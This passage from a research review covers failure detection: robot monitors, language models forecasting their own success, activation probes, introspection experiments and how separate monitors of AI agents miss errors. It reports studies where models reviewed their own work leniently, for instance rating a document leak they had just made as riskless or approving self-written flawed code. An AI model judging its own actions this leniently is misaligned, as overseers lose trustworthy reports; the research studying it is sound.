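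This requires no examples of failure and no assumption about how the scores vary. But it limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The new runs also have to resemble the old ones. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can all invalidate the guarantee, so a robot in long service needs recalibration. The detector is supposed to flag such changes when they affect the task, but if they are harmless, false alarms may increase.

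A single threshold may also suit some parts of a task better than others, because scores vary as a run progresses. Several detectors therefore use a threshold that changes over time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) builds one from the average scores of normal runs over time, plus a margin based on how far individual runs strayed from that average. It treats its false-alarm rate as approximate because it omits a small statistical correction. When Huang and colleagues used a constant threshold, their monitor detected 95.6 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 per cent of successful runs. With a varying threshold, it detected 87.5 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms. The better choice therefore depends on how harmful missed failures and false alarms are.

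### Detectors for learned robot policies

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE*, these models succeed on 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they have trained on, but only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones. Nobody writes down what each movement should achieve, so a detector has to get its expectations from elsewhere.

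One source of expectations is the robot's own plans. Most of these models plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts disagree, the model may be going wrong. Sentinel, which forms part of the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses this test to detect erratic behaviour. A second monitor, based on a vision-language model, detects when a robot behaves consistently but makes no progress. The thesis uses the same conformal method to prove a limit on false alarms over a whole run. But the consistency test compares many alternative plans at every step (256 in the original version), and generating just ten makes π0, a widely used model, about one and a half times slower.

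SAFE reads the model's internal activity instead, which adds less than a millisecond per step. The SAFE paper reports that a failing model's internal features tended to fall in the same region, whatever the task. A small network trained on successful and failed runs learns to recognise that region. One version adds up the network's scores over time, much like a cumulative sum without the drift.

AUC measures how well the scores separate failed runs from successful ones. It is the probability, as a percentage, that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On tasks absent from its training, SAFE averaged 78, and the best alternative averaged 74. Methods based on the model's confidence in each output did little better than chance, at 54 to 62.

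Some earlier detectors learn only from successful runs and treat anything unlike them as a failure. This is a poor assumption for a general-purpose robot, which often meets new tasks and can succeed at them. For comparison, SAFE adapted two such detectors to learn from failed runs as well, but both still fitted the training tasks too closely. In one simulator, one of them scored 85 on familiar tasks and 66 on new ones, while SAFE scored 90 and 85. SAFE's guarantee against false alarms is also weaker on new tasks, because it sets its threshold using familiar ones.

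SAFE also has a flaw in its training, which labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was doing well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels to teach a detector only that the highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one, and that scores should be higher after the sharpest rise than before it. The detector learns to locate the start of a failure without labels marking it. It improved balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier detector of this type. It was also more accurate than a vision-language model monitoring the robot, and over 2,000 times faster.

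Ma, Liu and Zhu (*FailureSpot*, 2026) went through runs frame by frame and marked when each failure began. They trained their detector on a small share of these labels and tested whether it could tell failing moments from normal ones. With π0 on new tasks, it scored 90.5 and SAFE scored 76.6. With OpenVLA, another model, its best version scored 66.5 and SAFE's best version scored 67.7, so neither was reliable.

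In their failed runs, some robots repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, some froze, and some made large movements that achieved nothing. Monitoring movements alone can miss such failures. Ma and colleagues trained one version of their detector only on signs such as inconsistent plans and unusually large or small movements. With π0 on new tasks, it scored about 31, well below chance, so it tended to rate failing moments as more normal than successful ones. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating a grasp, which produces very consistent movements. The programming agent that keeps editing the wrong copy of a file fails in the same way. To catch it, a monitor needs an expectation about progress, such as "the test results will change".

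Movements can still be informative. *ActProbe* (2026) uses them to warn of failures before they become visible, and reports a 9 per cent lead over other detectors at early detection on new tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests with π0, however, ActProbe was slightly better than SAFE at picking out failed runs but scored 55 to SAFE's 77 at picking out failing moments. The two results may be compatible, because Ma and colleagues counted a moment as a failure only once the robot had visibly gone wrong, so a correct early warning would count as a mistake.

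Detection time alone can also mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run has an excellent detection time but is useless. The paper therefore also reports a time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later correct detections.

### Detectors built on world models

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and its actions. Its predictions serve the same purpose as the expectations a designer writes for an action, but they cover whole camera images. Anderson and colleagues considered modelling the world impractical in 2006, but world models have since weakened that objection. Ward and colleagues' model has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters, although it relies on a large ready-made network to compress the images.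 It learns only from normal runs and covers only what the robot's cameras and joints register during its tasks, which is a very small part of the world.

Ward and colleagues tested two signs of trouble, the error in the model's prediction and the model's uncertainty about that prediction. Prediction error corresponds to a contradiction in Meta-AQUA. High uncertainty is the nearest equivalent to an outright impasse, which a neural network rarely reaches because it almost always produces some answer. In a simulated task of pushing a block into place, uncertainty generally rose when the researchers changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. On recordings of two-armed robots handling cables, their approach detected 3.8 per cent more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

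The choice of score made a much larger difference for Huang and colleagues, who tested surgical robots on four tasks, such as picking up a needle. They scored one world model's predictions in three ways. The model's uncertainty, which takes no account of what actually happened, detected only 4.1 per cent of the failures, although they had to calculate it differently from Ward and colleagues. The error in a single prediction detected 19.7 per cent, and this score can penalise a robot for doing something sensible in a slightly different way. Their own score measures how unlikely the observed image was, given the full range of outcomes the model predicted. It detected 95.6 per cent of the failures, or 83.4 per cent without information about the robot's commands.

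The average delay was 0.98 seconds, but it ranged from 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera to 3.4 seconds when an object started in an unusual place. The high detection rate also depended on a camera mounted on the robot's wrist, and was 46.2 per cent with a fixed camera. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures. The monitor detected 98.7 per cent of these, compared with 87.8 per cent of the failures that occurred naturally.

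The value of such a monitor depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose one run in a hundred fails and the monitor performs as it did in the tests. In 1,000 runs, it would catch between nine and ten of the ten failures and raise about 25 false alarms. By Anderson and colleagues' condition, the monitor is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a failure is at least 2.6 times the harm of a false alarm. This seems likely for a surgical robot that can pause safely, but less likely for a robot that sorts parcels.

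Zollicoffer and colleagues tried to avoid using a threshold. Their agent's world model estimates the current state from the latest image and its memory of earlier ones. The detector compares this full estimate with three others, made from memory alone, from the image alone, and from neither. In a familiar world, the first two should differ from the full estimate by less, in total, than the third does. For example, if the estimate from memory is off by 2, the one from the image by 3, and the one from neither by 8, the observation is normal because 2 + 3 is less than 8. If cars vanish from the image and the estimate from memory is now off by 7, the sum rises to 10, which is more than 8, so the detector reports a change.

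In video games and simulated robots, this detector raised false alarms at a rate of 1 per cent or less. RIQN, an earlier detector that uses a cumulative sum, averaged around 30 per cent, even after tuning for each environment. RIQN was sometimes much faster. In one version of a pole-balancing task, it reacted within about 6 steps of a change, while the new detector took 49. But its false-alarm rate on that task was as high as 68 per cent, so many of its quick detections may have been luck. Because the new detector has no threshold, an operator who would accept more false alarms for a faster warning has nothing to adjust.

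An agent that monitors its rewards misses real changes in places it doesn't visit, and one that monitors the world with a learned model can raise false alarms there. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always walked from the left of a room, through a door, to a goal on the right. It had no reason to look back, so its world model never learned what the door looks like from the other side. When the researchers disabled the goal, the detector often reacted to the unfamiliar view of the door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 after training that started from both sides of the room.

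## Whether a language model can notice its own errors

The robot detectors take readings from a policy that cannot access those readings itself. Perlis and his colleagues wanted the agent to notice problems itself. This was easy to arrange in their systems because the designer chose where the agent stored its expectations and past rewards, and wrote the code that compared them. Language models were not built with a designated place for this information. A model can read its transcript, which contains its instructions, its earlier reasoning and actions, and its tools' outputs. It is less clear whether it can also read anything from its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token.

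*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes what an agent needs in order to reason about itself. It starts from the Common Model, which summarises what several programs for simulating human thought have in common, and adds a short status report from each module to the agent's working memory. The report might show that a memory search failed, how certain a result is, or that an answer seems to exist but can't be recalled. The proposal also adds a searchable record of past episodes, which a language-model agent already has in its transcript. Such an agent has no built-in status reports, though, so it depends on training having produced something that does the same job.

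An agent could use such information to predict whether it will succeed at a task, notice an error while working, judge the finished work, or report on its internal state. Each ability needs its own test. For example, a model might judge its finished code well just by reading it as any other reviewer would.

### Forecasting success before a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models from three companies could predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The models estimated their chance of solving each task before trying it, with hidden reasoning turned off so that they couldn't solve the task first. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

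Overconfidence is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish tasks the model will solve from tasks it will fail. A developer can subtract 30 from forecasts that are always 30 points too high, but no correction will separate the two kinds of task if the model gives them the same forecast. The AUC from the robot studies measures this separation, with 50 meaning chance.

In a second experiment, the models were offered nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure lost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see the results of earlier contracts in the transcript. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers,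 and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Sonnet earned more by becoming more cautious, but its forecasts did not get better at separating one task from another. All the models continued to predict success rates above 50 per cent, even when given a record of failures. The grid-world learners of 2006 used simple arithmetic to calculate an expectation from a similar record. A harness could do the same for a language model by calculating its recent success rate and adding it to the prompt.

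Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested models' forecasts of their own success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points.

### Doubt during a task

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their success again after every tool call on 499 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models gained evidence about how the task was going. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned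 at length before acting did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend on 100 harder repairs. They gave the unfinished transcript to a second agent built on the same model and asked it to forecast the chance of success when the work was 25, 50 and 75 per cent complete. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average forecast fell from 58 per cent to 37 and then 17, while the true success rate was 27 per cent. But confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, and the AUC dropped from 62 to 52. A harness that stopped work whenever confidence became low would have stopped successful and failing runs almost equally often. With Gemini 3 Pro, the AUC rose from 49 to 64.

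A forecast of failure may have a good AUC but still be a poor guide to whether the current attempt is going wrong, which is what an agent in trouble needs to know. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 agents on simulated household tasks. One agent's confidence had an AUC of 88 when the comparison was between different tasks, but only 65 when it was between successful and failed attempts at the same task, so it mostly reflected how hard the task was. Counting the steps taken so far did better on attempts at the same task, with an AUC of 75, presumably because failed attempts run longer.

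### Reading errors from activations

A model might carry information about an error without expressing it. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, much as the SAFE detector does for robots. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested probes on nine models as they wrote out their reasoning. From the first step, before any error had appeared in the text, a probe could predict with an AUC of 0.79 whether the final answer would be wrong. A classifier that read only the text reached 0.59. The models' own confidence ratings were only slightly lower when they were wrong, averaging 4.55 out of 5, than when they were right, averaging 4.87.

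A probe that signals an error before the model has made one may have detected only that the question was hard. *No Answer Needed* (2025) shows that probes can predict whether an answer will be correct from activations recorded after the model reads the question but before it answers, but *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that this works less well for mathematics than for trivia.

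*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's activations carry information about a particular answer or only about the difficulty of the question. The study used models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. After controlling for difficulty, early activations added little to predicting which answers were right across different questions. But they still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty can't explain that result, so some of the signal concerns the particular attempt.

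A probe may also be unnecessary. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a small gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers is a sign of doubt. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of the knowledge that probes seem to uncover is present in these probabilities. Probes added between 0.8 and 7.6 points of AUC beyond what the probabilities provided. A developer who can see the probabilities could therefore get most of the benefit without access to the model's internals.

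A probe may also do the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the right result of a calculation when the model had given a wrong one. The model might have computed the right result and failed to use it, or the probe might have learned to do the arithmetic from the numbers in the question. The probes were accurate only in the deeper layers, which counts against the second explanation because the numbers should have been available earlier. Even so, the paper does not conclude that the model had a clean representation of the right answer.

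### Judging finished work

A reviewer with a finished solution has more information than one with only a task description. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether this information helps an agent forecast success by giving each completed repair to a fresh agent built on the same model. The agent could read the code but not run it. One version reviewed the repair, and another was told to look for bugs first. Each cell below gives the average forecast of success, followed by the AUC.

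| Model | True success rate | Before the task | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 62 | 73%, 58 | 61%, 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 53 | 77%, 51 | 62%, 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 64 | 61%, 55 | 47%, 64 |

Seeing the solution did not help the models separate good repairs from bad ones. In all three cases the AUC was slightly lower than before the task, though with only 100 tasks each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem. On one task, an agent gave a repair a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand, because the work depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82 per cent, but the repair failed.

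Telling a reviewer to look for bugs sometimes led to a better review. One failed repair added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue should fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the repair an 85 per cent chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and put the chance at 25 per cent.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug-finding instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad repairs by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary forecasts removed almost all of their overconfidence and worked better than the bug-finding instruction. With the other two models, forecasts fell more for bad repairs than for good ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude), but these differences could be due to chance. The bug-finding review cost 52 cents per repair, compared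 with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

### Leniency towards its own work

In those reviews, a fresh agent received the repair as someone else's work. Many coding agents instead check their work by answering a follow-up question in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements across ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In the baseline, the user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the same action appeared as the model's own work, either in its previous turn or in the same response as the rating. Any difference in the ratings therefore had to come from how the action was presented.

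Models judged the correctness of their own code most accurately in a new conversation. The AUC, which is the chance of ranking a random correct solution above a random wrong one, was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when the code was in the previous turn, and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one response. Staying in the same conversation raised ratings more for wrong code than for correct code. In one setting, a model became five times more likely to approve code with a security flaw that someone had tricked it into adding.

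Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the effect.

Telling the model that it had written the code usually made a difference of less than half a point out of ten. The effect depended on the code appearing as the model's turn in the conversation, and was strongest when the model really had written it. When the code came from another model, the AUC stayed at 99 even in the lenient formats. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples from elsewhere would therefore overestimate how well it works on the agent's own actions.

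Models can have good reasons to prefer their own work, so experiments need to separate those reasons from favouritism. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both preferred GPT's repairs. GPT gave its own repairs an average of 74 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave GPT's 91 per cent and its own 72. GPT may therefore have preferred its own repairs because they looked better, not because they were its own. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the action fixed.

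Khullar and colleagues' AUC of 99 is far above the 51 to 58 that ordinary reviewers achieved in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. Kaddour's tests used harder repairs, which changed about four files on average, and this probably explains much of the gap. The drop in performance is therefore more informative than the starting level. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks, so the size of the effect over a long working session is unknown. The simple remedy is to move the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating.

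### Detecting an inserted thought

A model that says it feels uncertain may only be imitating how people talk. To find out whether its report depends on an internal state, a researcher has to change that state without changing the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first published in 2025.

In concept injection, a researcher records a model's activations as it prepares to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracts its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread. The researcher then tells the model that thoughts may be inserted into its network and asks whether it detects one. On some trials the researcher adds the bread pattern to the activations in one layer, and on others adds nothing.

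When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it on about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The prompt was identical on both kinds of trial, so a model that used only the visible text would report an inserted thought equally often on each.

The model could succeed without introspection in two other ways. The injection could make it start talking about bread and then notice its own odd words, so Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before naming the concept. The injection might also make the model say yes to everything, so he repeated the injection with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

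Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary error detection. Lindsey wrote "bread" as the model's answer where the word made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the activation pattern for "bread" into the model before the answer, it more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Inserting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. The model seems to compare what it said with an earlier internal record of what it was about to say, which is very similar to checking an action against an expectation.

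### What the injection experiments leave open

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54 per cent of injections, but the share it both detected and correctly named was at most 14 per cent at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. It seems to have detected that something was odd and then guessed what it was.

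They also found that some of the yes answers were not introspective. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that a different model had received an inserted thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the main result held up, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands. Detection rates in the main test were higher than this, so a real effect remained, but it may not remain in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the detection question with questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that injection made small open models more likely to answer yes to both.

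In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could tell a change to their activations from a strange prompt. On some trials they injected a concept into the model's activations, and on others they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. When asked to choose between a change to the text, a change to their activations and no change, the models failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama-3.1-70B scored close to chance and tended to answer that its activations had been changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general, with no special access to their internal states.

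Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a 2025 study in which Ji-An and colleagues taught models to monitor their own activations. Ji-An's team sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to sort new ones, which it did well. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well from the words alone. When they removed the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to near what it would get by always guessing the more common label. The same objection applies to Ji-An and colleagues' evidence that models can control their activations, since a model can shift its activations just by writing about a different subject. Lindsey reduced this problem by asking models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The activations for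 aquariums were stronger than when he told the models not to think about aquariums, but he accepts that such control may not require introspection.

A general sense that something is wrong would still be useful for anomaly detection, because an agent could note an anomaly even if it had to assess the cause by other means. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could detect injections by raising an alarm whenever activations become unusually large. They deny that this would be introspection, but it might be good enough for engineering purposes.

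The more serious limitation is that injection experiments test whether a model notices a thought inserted into its activations, and a mistake may not disturb the activations at all. When an agent misreads a file path, for example, its later activations may be entirely normal for a model working with that path, so a mechanism that detects disturbances would miss the error. Lindsey also warns that injection puts models in an unnatural situation. No injection experiment so far shows what share of its own errors a model would detect if it detects 20 per cent of inserted thoughts.

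### From carrying information to acting on it

Information about an error has to get from the model's activations into its answer, and from there into its next action. Much of that information seems to be lost before it reaches the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value from the model's last layer on 74 per cent of the trials in which the model answered incorrectly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that activations just after an answer predicted which mistakes the model could correct, while its stated confidence did not.

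*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections in the open model Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. Features in later layers produce "no" by default, and features in earlier layers respond to an injection by suppressing them. If the early response is too weak, the model answers "no" even though part of the network has registered the change. Removing the pattern of activity behind the model's refusals raised detection at a moderate injection strength from 11 to 64 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent. Training models to deny having thoughts may therefore also teach them to deny detecting an injected one.

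Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an injection that was clearly visible in its middle layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

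A signal that reveals an error can't necessarily be used to correct it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested four interventions to correct the errors its probes had detected, and all four failed. In one, copying activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning made the output incoherent. The signal seems to reflect errors without controlling them.

Models seem to be better at acting on their forecasts than at making them. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts. The models took bad contracts because they overestimated their chances of success, and declined contracts when their forecasts were low enough. This suggests that a developer could help by giving the models a better estimate. For example, a harness could run a probe and put its score in the transcript, or pause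 the task when the score is high. The agent may still fail to correct the error.

### Self-monitoring or a separate monitor

A designer can have the agent check itself or build a separate system to check it. Laird and colleagues prefer a single system to the separate meta-level of Nelson and Narens. Their agent reasons about itself with the same machinery and knowledge it uses for everything else, and can switch quickly between this and its other reasoning. But one of their examples shows a weakness. A robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator closes the door after each item and opens it again for the next. Every action succeeds, so no status report indicates a problem, and the robot reviews its behaviour only after an instructor tells it to improve.

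Language models' self-reports include little of what probes can find in their activations, which weakens the usual argument for self-monitoring, that an agent has access to its own internal state. A separate monitor can also read the activations if the developer has access to them. Developers who use a model through a company's online service often don't have this access, so their monitors have to rely on the transcript.

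Self-monitoring takes less computation than separate monitoring because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the processing the model has already done on the transcript, while a separate monitor has to read it from the beginning. But as Khullar and colleagues point out, the review will probably be more lenient. Using a new conversation with the same model removes much of that leniency, though it keeps the model's other weaknesses. A model that misunderstands a programming library when writing code will probably misunderstand it when reviewing the code.

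Using a model from another company may not solve this. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed before the repair began on whether it would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were right. With the bug-finding instruction, they agreed in 44 per cent of cases, and 38 per cent of those shared forecasts were right. Much of the original agreement must have come from all three models predicting success almost every time, so it is good evidence of a shared bias but weaker evidence that the models overlook the same bugs.

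A separate monitor also raises the question of who checks the monitor. If the answer is a second monitor, that one needs checking too, and so on without end. The reply is that no monitor has to be perfect, so long as the monitors don't all fail on the same cases. The share of errors that two monitors both miss is

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two monitors each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20 per cent of the errors that got past the first, so 4 per cent escape both. If the second catches half of what the first missed, 10 per cent escape. If they make identical mistakes, 20 per cent still escape and the second monitor adds nothing. A third independent monitor with the same miss rate would reduce the 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Each addition removes fewer errors than the one before, so a designer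 can stop when the errors another monitor would catch no longer justify running it.

False alarms from independent monitors also add up. If two monitors each wrongly stop 5 per cent of good runs, and either can stop a run, together they stop almost 10 per cent of good runs if they are independent, but only 5 per cent if they are identical. By Anderson and colleagues' condition, the second monitor is worth having only if the extra errors it catches outweigh the extra interruptions.

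To find out how independent two monitors are, a developer has to run both on the same failures and count how many both miss, because their separate scores don't show this. The failures should come from the agent's own work, in the format it will use in practice, since Khullar and colleagues found that borrowed examples hide a model's leniency toward its own work.

Giving the monitors different information probably makes their mistakes differ more reliably than giving them different models. When the programming agent edits the wrong copy of a file, a second model that reads the same transcript sees the same successful edits and may well accept the same explanation for the failing tests. A few lines of code that report which file the program loads would expose the mistake, regardless of how well either model judges its own work.

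## Diagnosing the anomaly

An agent that detects an anomaly still has to work out what to repair. If an expected reward doesn't arrive, for example, someone may have moved it, or the agent's reward sensor may have broken. The general-purpose metacognitive loop is designed to distinguish such cases using three linked networks of concepts, called ontologies. They cover indications (what looks wrong), failures (what may have caused it) and responses (what might help).

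### Following a missing reward

Schmill and colleagues use the grid-world learner as their example. The agent moves to a square where it has always found a reward. It expects the reward, and it expects one of its coordinates to fall by one and the other to stay the same. Someone has moved the reward, so the coordinates match its expectations but no reward arrives.

The loop first describes the violation in general terms, as a reward sensor whose reading stayed the same when it should have changed. This raises the probability of an indication called "reward not received", which could apply to any host that earns rewards. The indication links to two entries in the failure network, "sensor failure" and "model error". Sensor failure divides into sensors that report nothing and sensors that report false data, and model error divides into errors in the agent's predictions and errors in its procedures.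 In Q-learning, a missing reward often means that the table no longer fits the world, so the loop treats the predictions as the likely source of the problem.

From there, a link leads to the general response "modify predictive models", and then to actions that this host can take, such as resetting its table or exploring more. If several responses might help, the loop considers the resources each would use. The host's designer supplies the expectations and the available actions, while the general concepts that connect them should stay the same for every host.

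Earlier versions of the loop had no failure network and mapped signs directly to responses. Schmill and colleagues added it because one sign can have several causes, and because some causes can be identified only from several signs together. For example, a broken reward sensor looks like a moved reward until the agent visits another rewarded square and gets nothing there either. A designer could instead write a response for every combination of signs, but ten signs that may each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations. With a list of causes, the designer only has to specify how each sign relates to each cause and which responses suit each cause.

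### Weighing the possible causes

Schmill, Josyula and colleagues describe a version in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* where an active concept activates the concepts it links to. A later version uses a Bayesian network, which gives each concept a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. The loop can observe the indications directly, but it has to infer the failures.

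As an invented example, suppose that before the anomaly, the agent puts the probability of a sensor failure at 0.05 and of a model error at 0.15. That leaves 0.80 for neither, in which case a missing reward would be due to chance. To update each probability, the agent multiplies it by the chance of a missing reward in that case, then divides by the sum of the three products, 0.175.

| Possible cause | Probability before | Chance of a missing reward | Product | Probability after |
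|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.26 |
| Model error | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.51 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.23 |

A missing reward is more likely if the sensor is broken than if the model is wrong, but a model error is still the more probable cause because model errors were three times as common to begin with. Its probability is only 0.51, which is a weak basis for discarding a table that took 10,000 moves to learn.

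The agent can improve its diagnosis by visiting another square where it expects a reward. The chance of getting nothing there is 0.9 if the sensor has failed, 0.1 if the agent's model was wrong about the first square, and 0.05 if nothing is wrong. If the second reward is missing too, the probability of a sensor failure rises to 0.79 and that of a model error falls to 0.17. If the reward arrives, the probability of a sensor failure is 0.04 and that of a model error is 0.66. A visit of a few moves could therefore keep the agent from relearning everything with a broken sensor.

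This calculation assumes only one cause can apply at a time. According to Cox and colleagues, the loop's network treats each failure as a separate statement that may be true or false, so a sensor and a model can both be at fault.

### Where the numbers and categories come from

The result depends heavily on the prior probabilities. If these were 0.15 for a sensor failure and 0.05 for a model error, the same missing reward would raise them to 0.66 and 0.15. In 2007, Anderson and colleagues had not settled how strong to make the links in their networks. They didn't know whether one set of values would suit most hosts or each host would have to learn its own. They also described the links between the networks as very sparse. A host could learn the link strengths by recording which repairs worked, but it would learn slowly about rare failures and nothing about those it had never experienced.

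The designers chose the categories by hand and were still revising them. Two of their papers trace the same event, the destruction of a tank in the video game Bolo. The tank's program captures small forts by driving over them, which works until it meets an armoured fort that shoots back. Anderson and colleagues classify this as a kind of death, which suggests either a model error or a wasteful plan. Schmill and colleagues classify it as an "unanticipated state change", which suggests a model error or, less probably, a faulty sensor. Both classifications include the correct diagnosis, a model error, but if that diagnosis failed, the agent would next consider a wasteful plan under the first and a faulty sensor under the second.

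### Can a short list cover unforeseen failures?

Haidarian and colleagues argue that a designer can list kinds of failure without foreseeing each instance. For example, a designer can include "model error" without having thought of armoured forts. The group claims that a modest list of such abstract kinds can accommodate nearly every anomaly.

Schmill and colleagues support this by showing that the same concepts apply to a very different system. When a user rejects the dialogue program's choice of "the Boston train", the program ends up with contradictory beliefs about what the user wants. The loop classifies this as an unanticipated state change, like the loss of the tank. It first treats the program's model of the user's wishes as the likely fault and drops the older command. If the user complains again, the contradiction returns, which counts against that diagnosis. The loop then treats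 the program's procedure as the likely fault, particularly its assumption that any train in Boston would do.

As with the general responses, the entries must be specific enough to lead to a useful repair, as well as covering a wide range of failures. "Model error" contains no information about armour. In the tank's case, the failure network directed the program to a separate procedure, which compared the failed attempts with the successful ones and found that the forts differed in their armour. This comparison provided the more informative part of the diagnosis.

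To test the claim properly, researchers would have to settle the list in advance, attach the loop to new hosts, and let other people choose the failures. They could then measure how often the loop identified the right cause, and whether its diagnoses led to better repairs than trying the same responses in a fixed order. They could also count how many new categories each additional host required. If new hosts soon stopped requiring new categories, this would be good evidence that the list is small.

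Schmill and colleagues accept that the grid-world learner is too simple for such a test, because a programmer could anticipate its few failures and write the responses directly into it. So they began building a larger testbed around a simulated Mars rover with seven actions and eight sensors and state variables. They plan to include a language interface and a component that enforces security rules, so that failures can also arise from the interaction between components.

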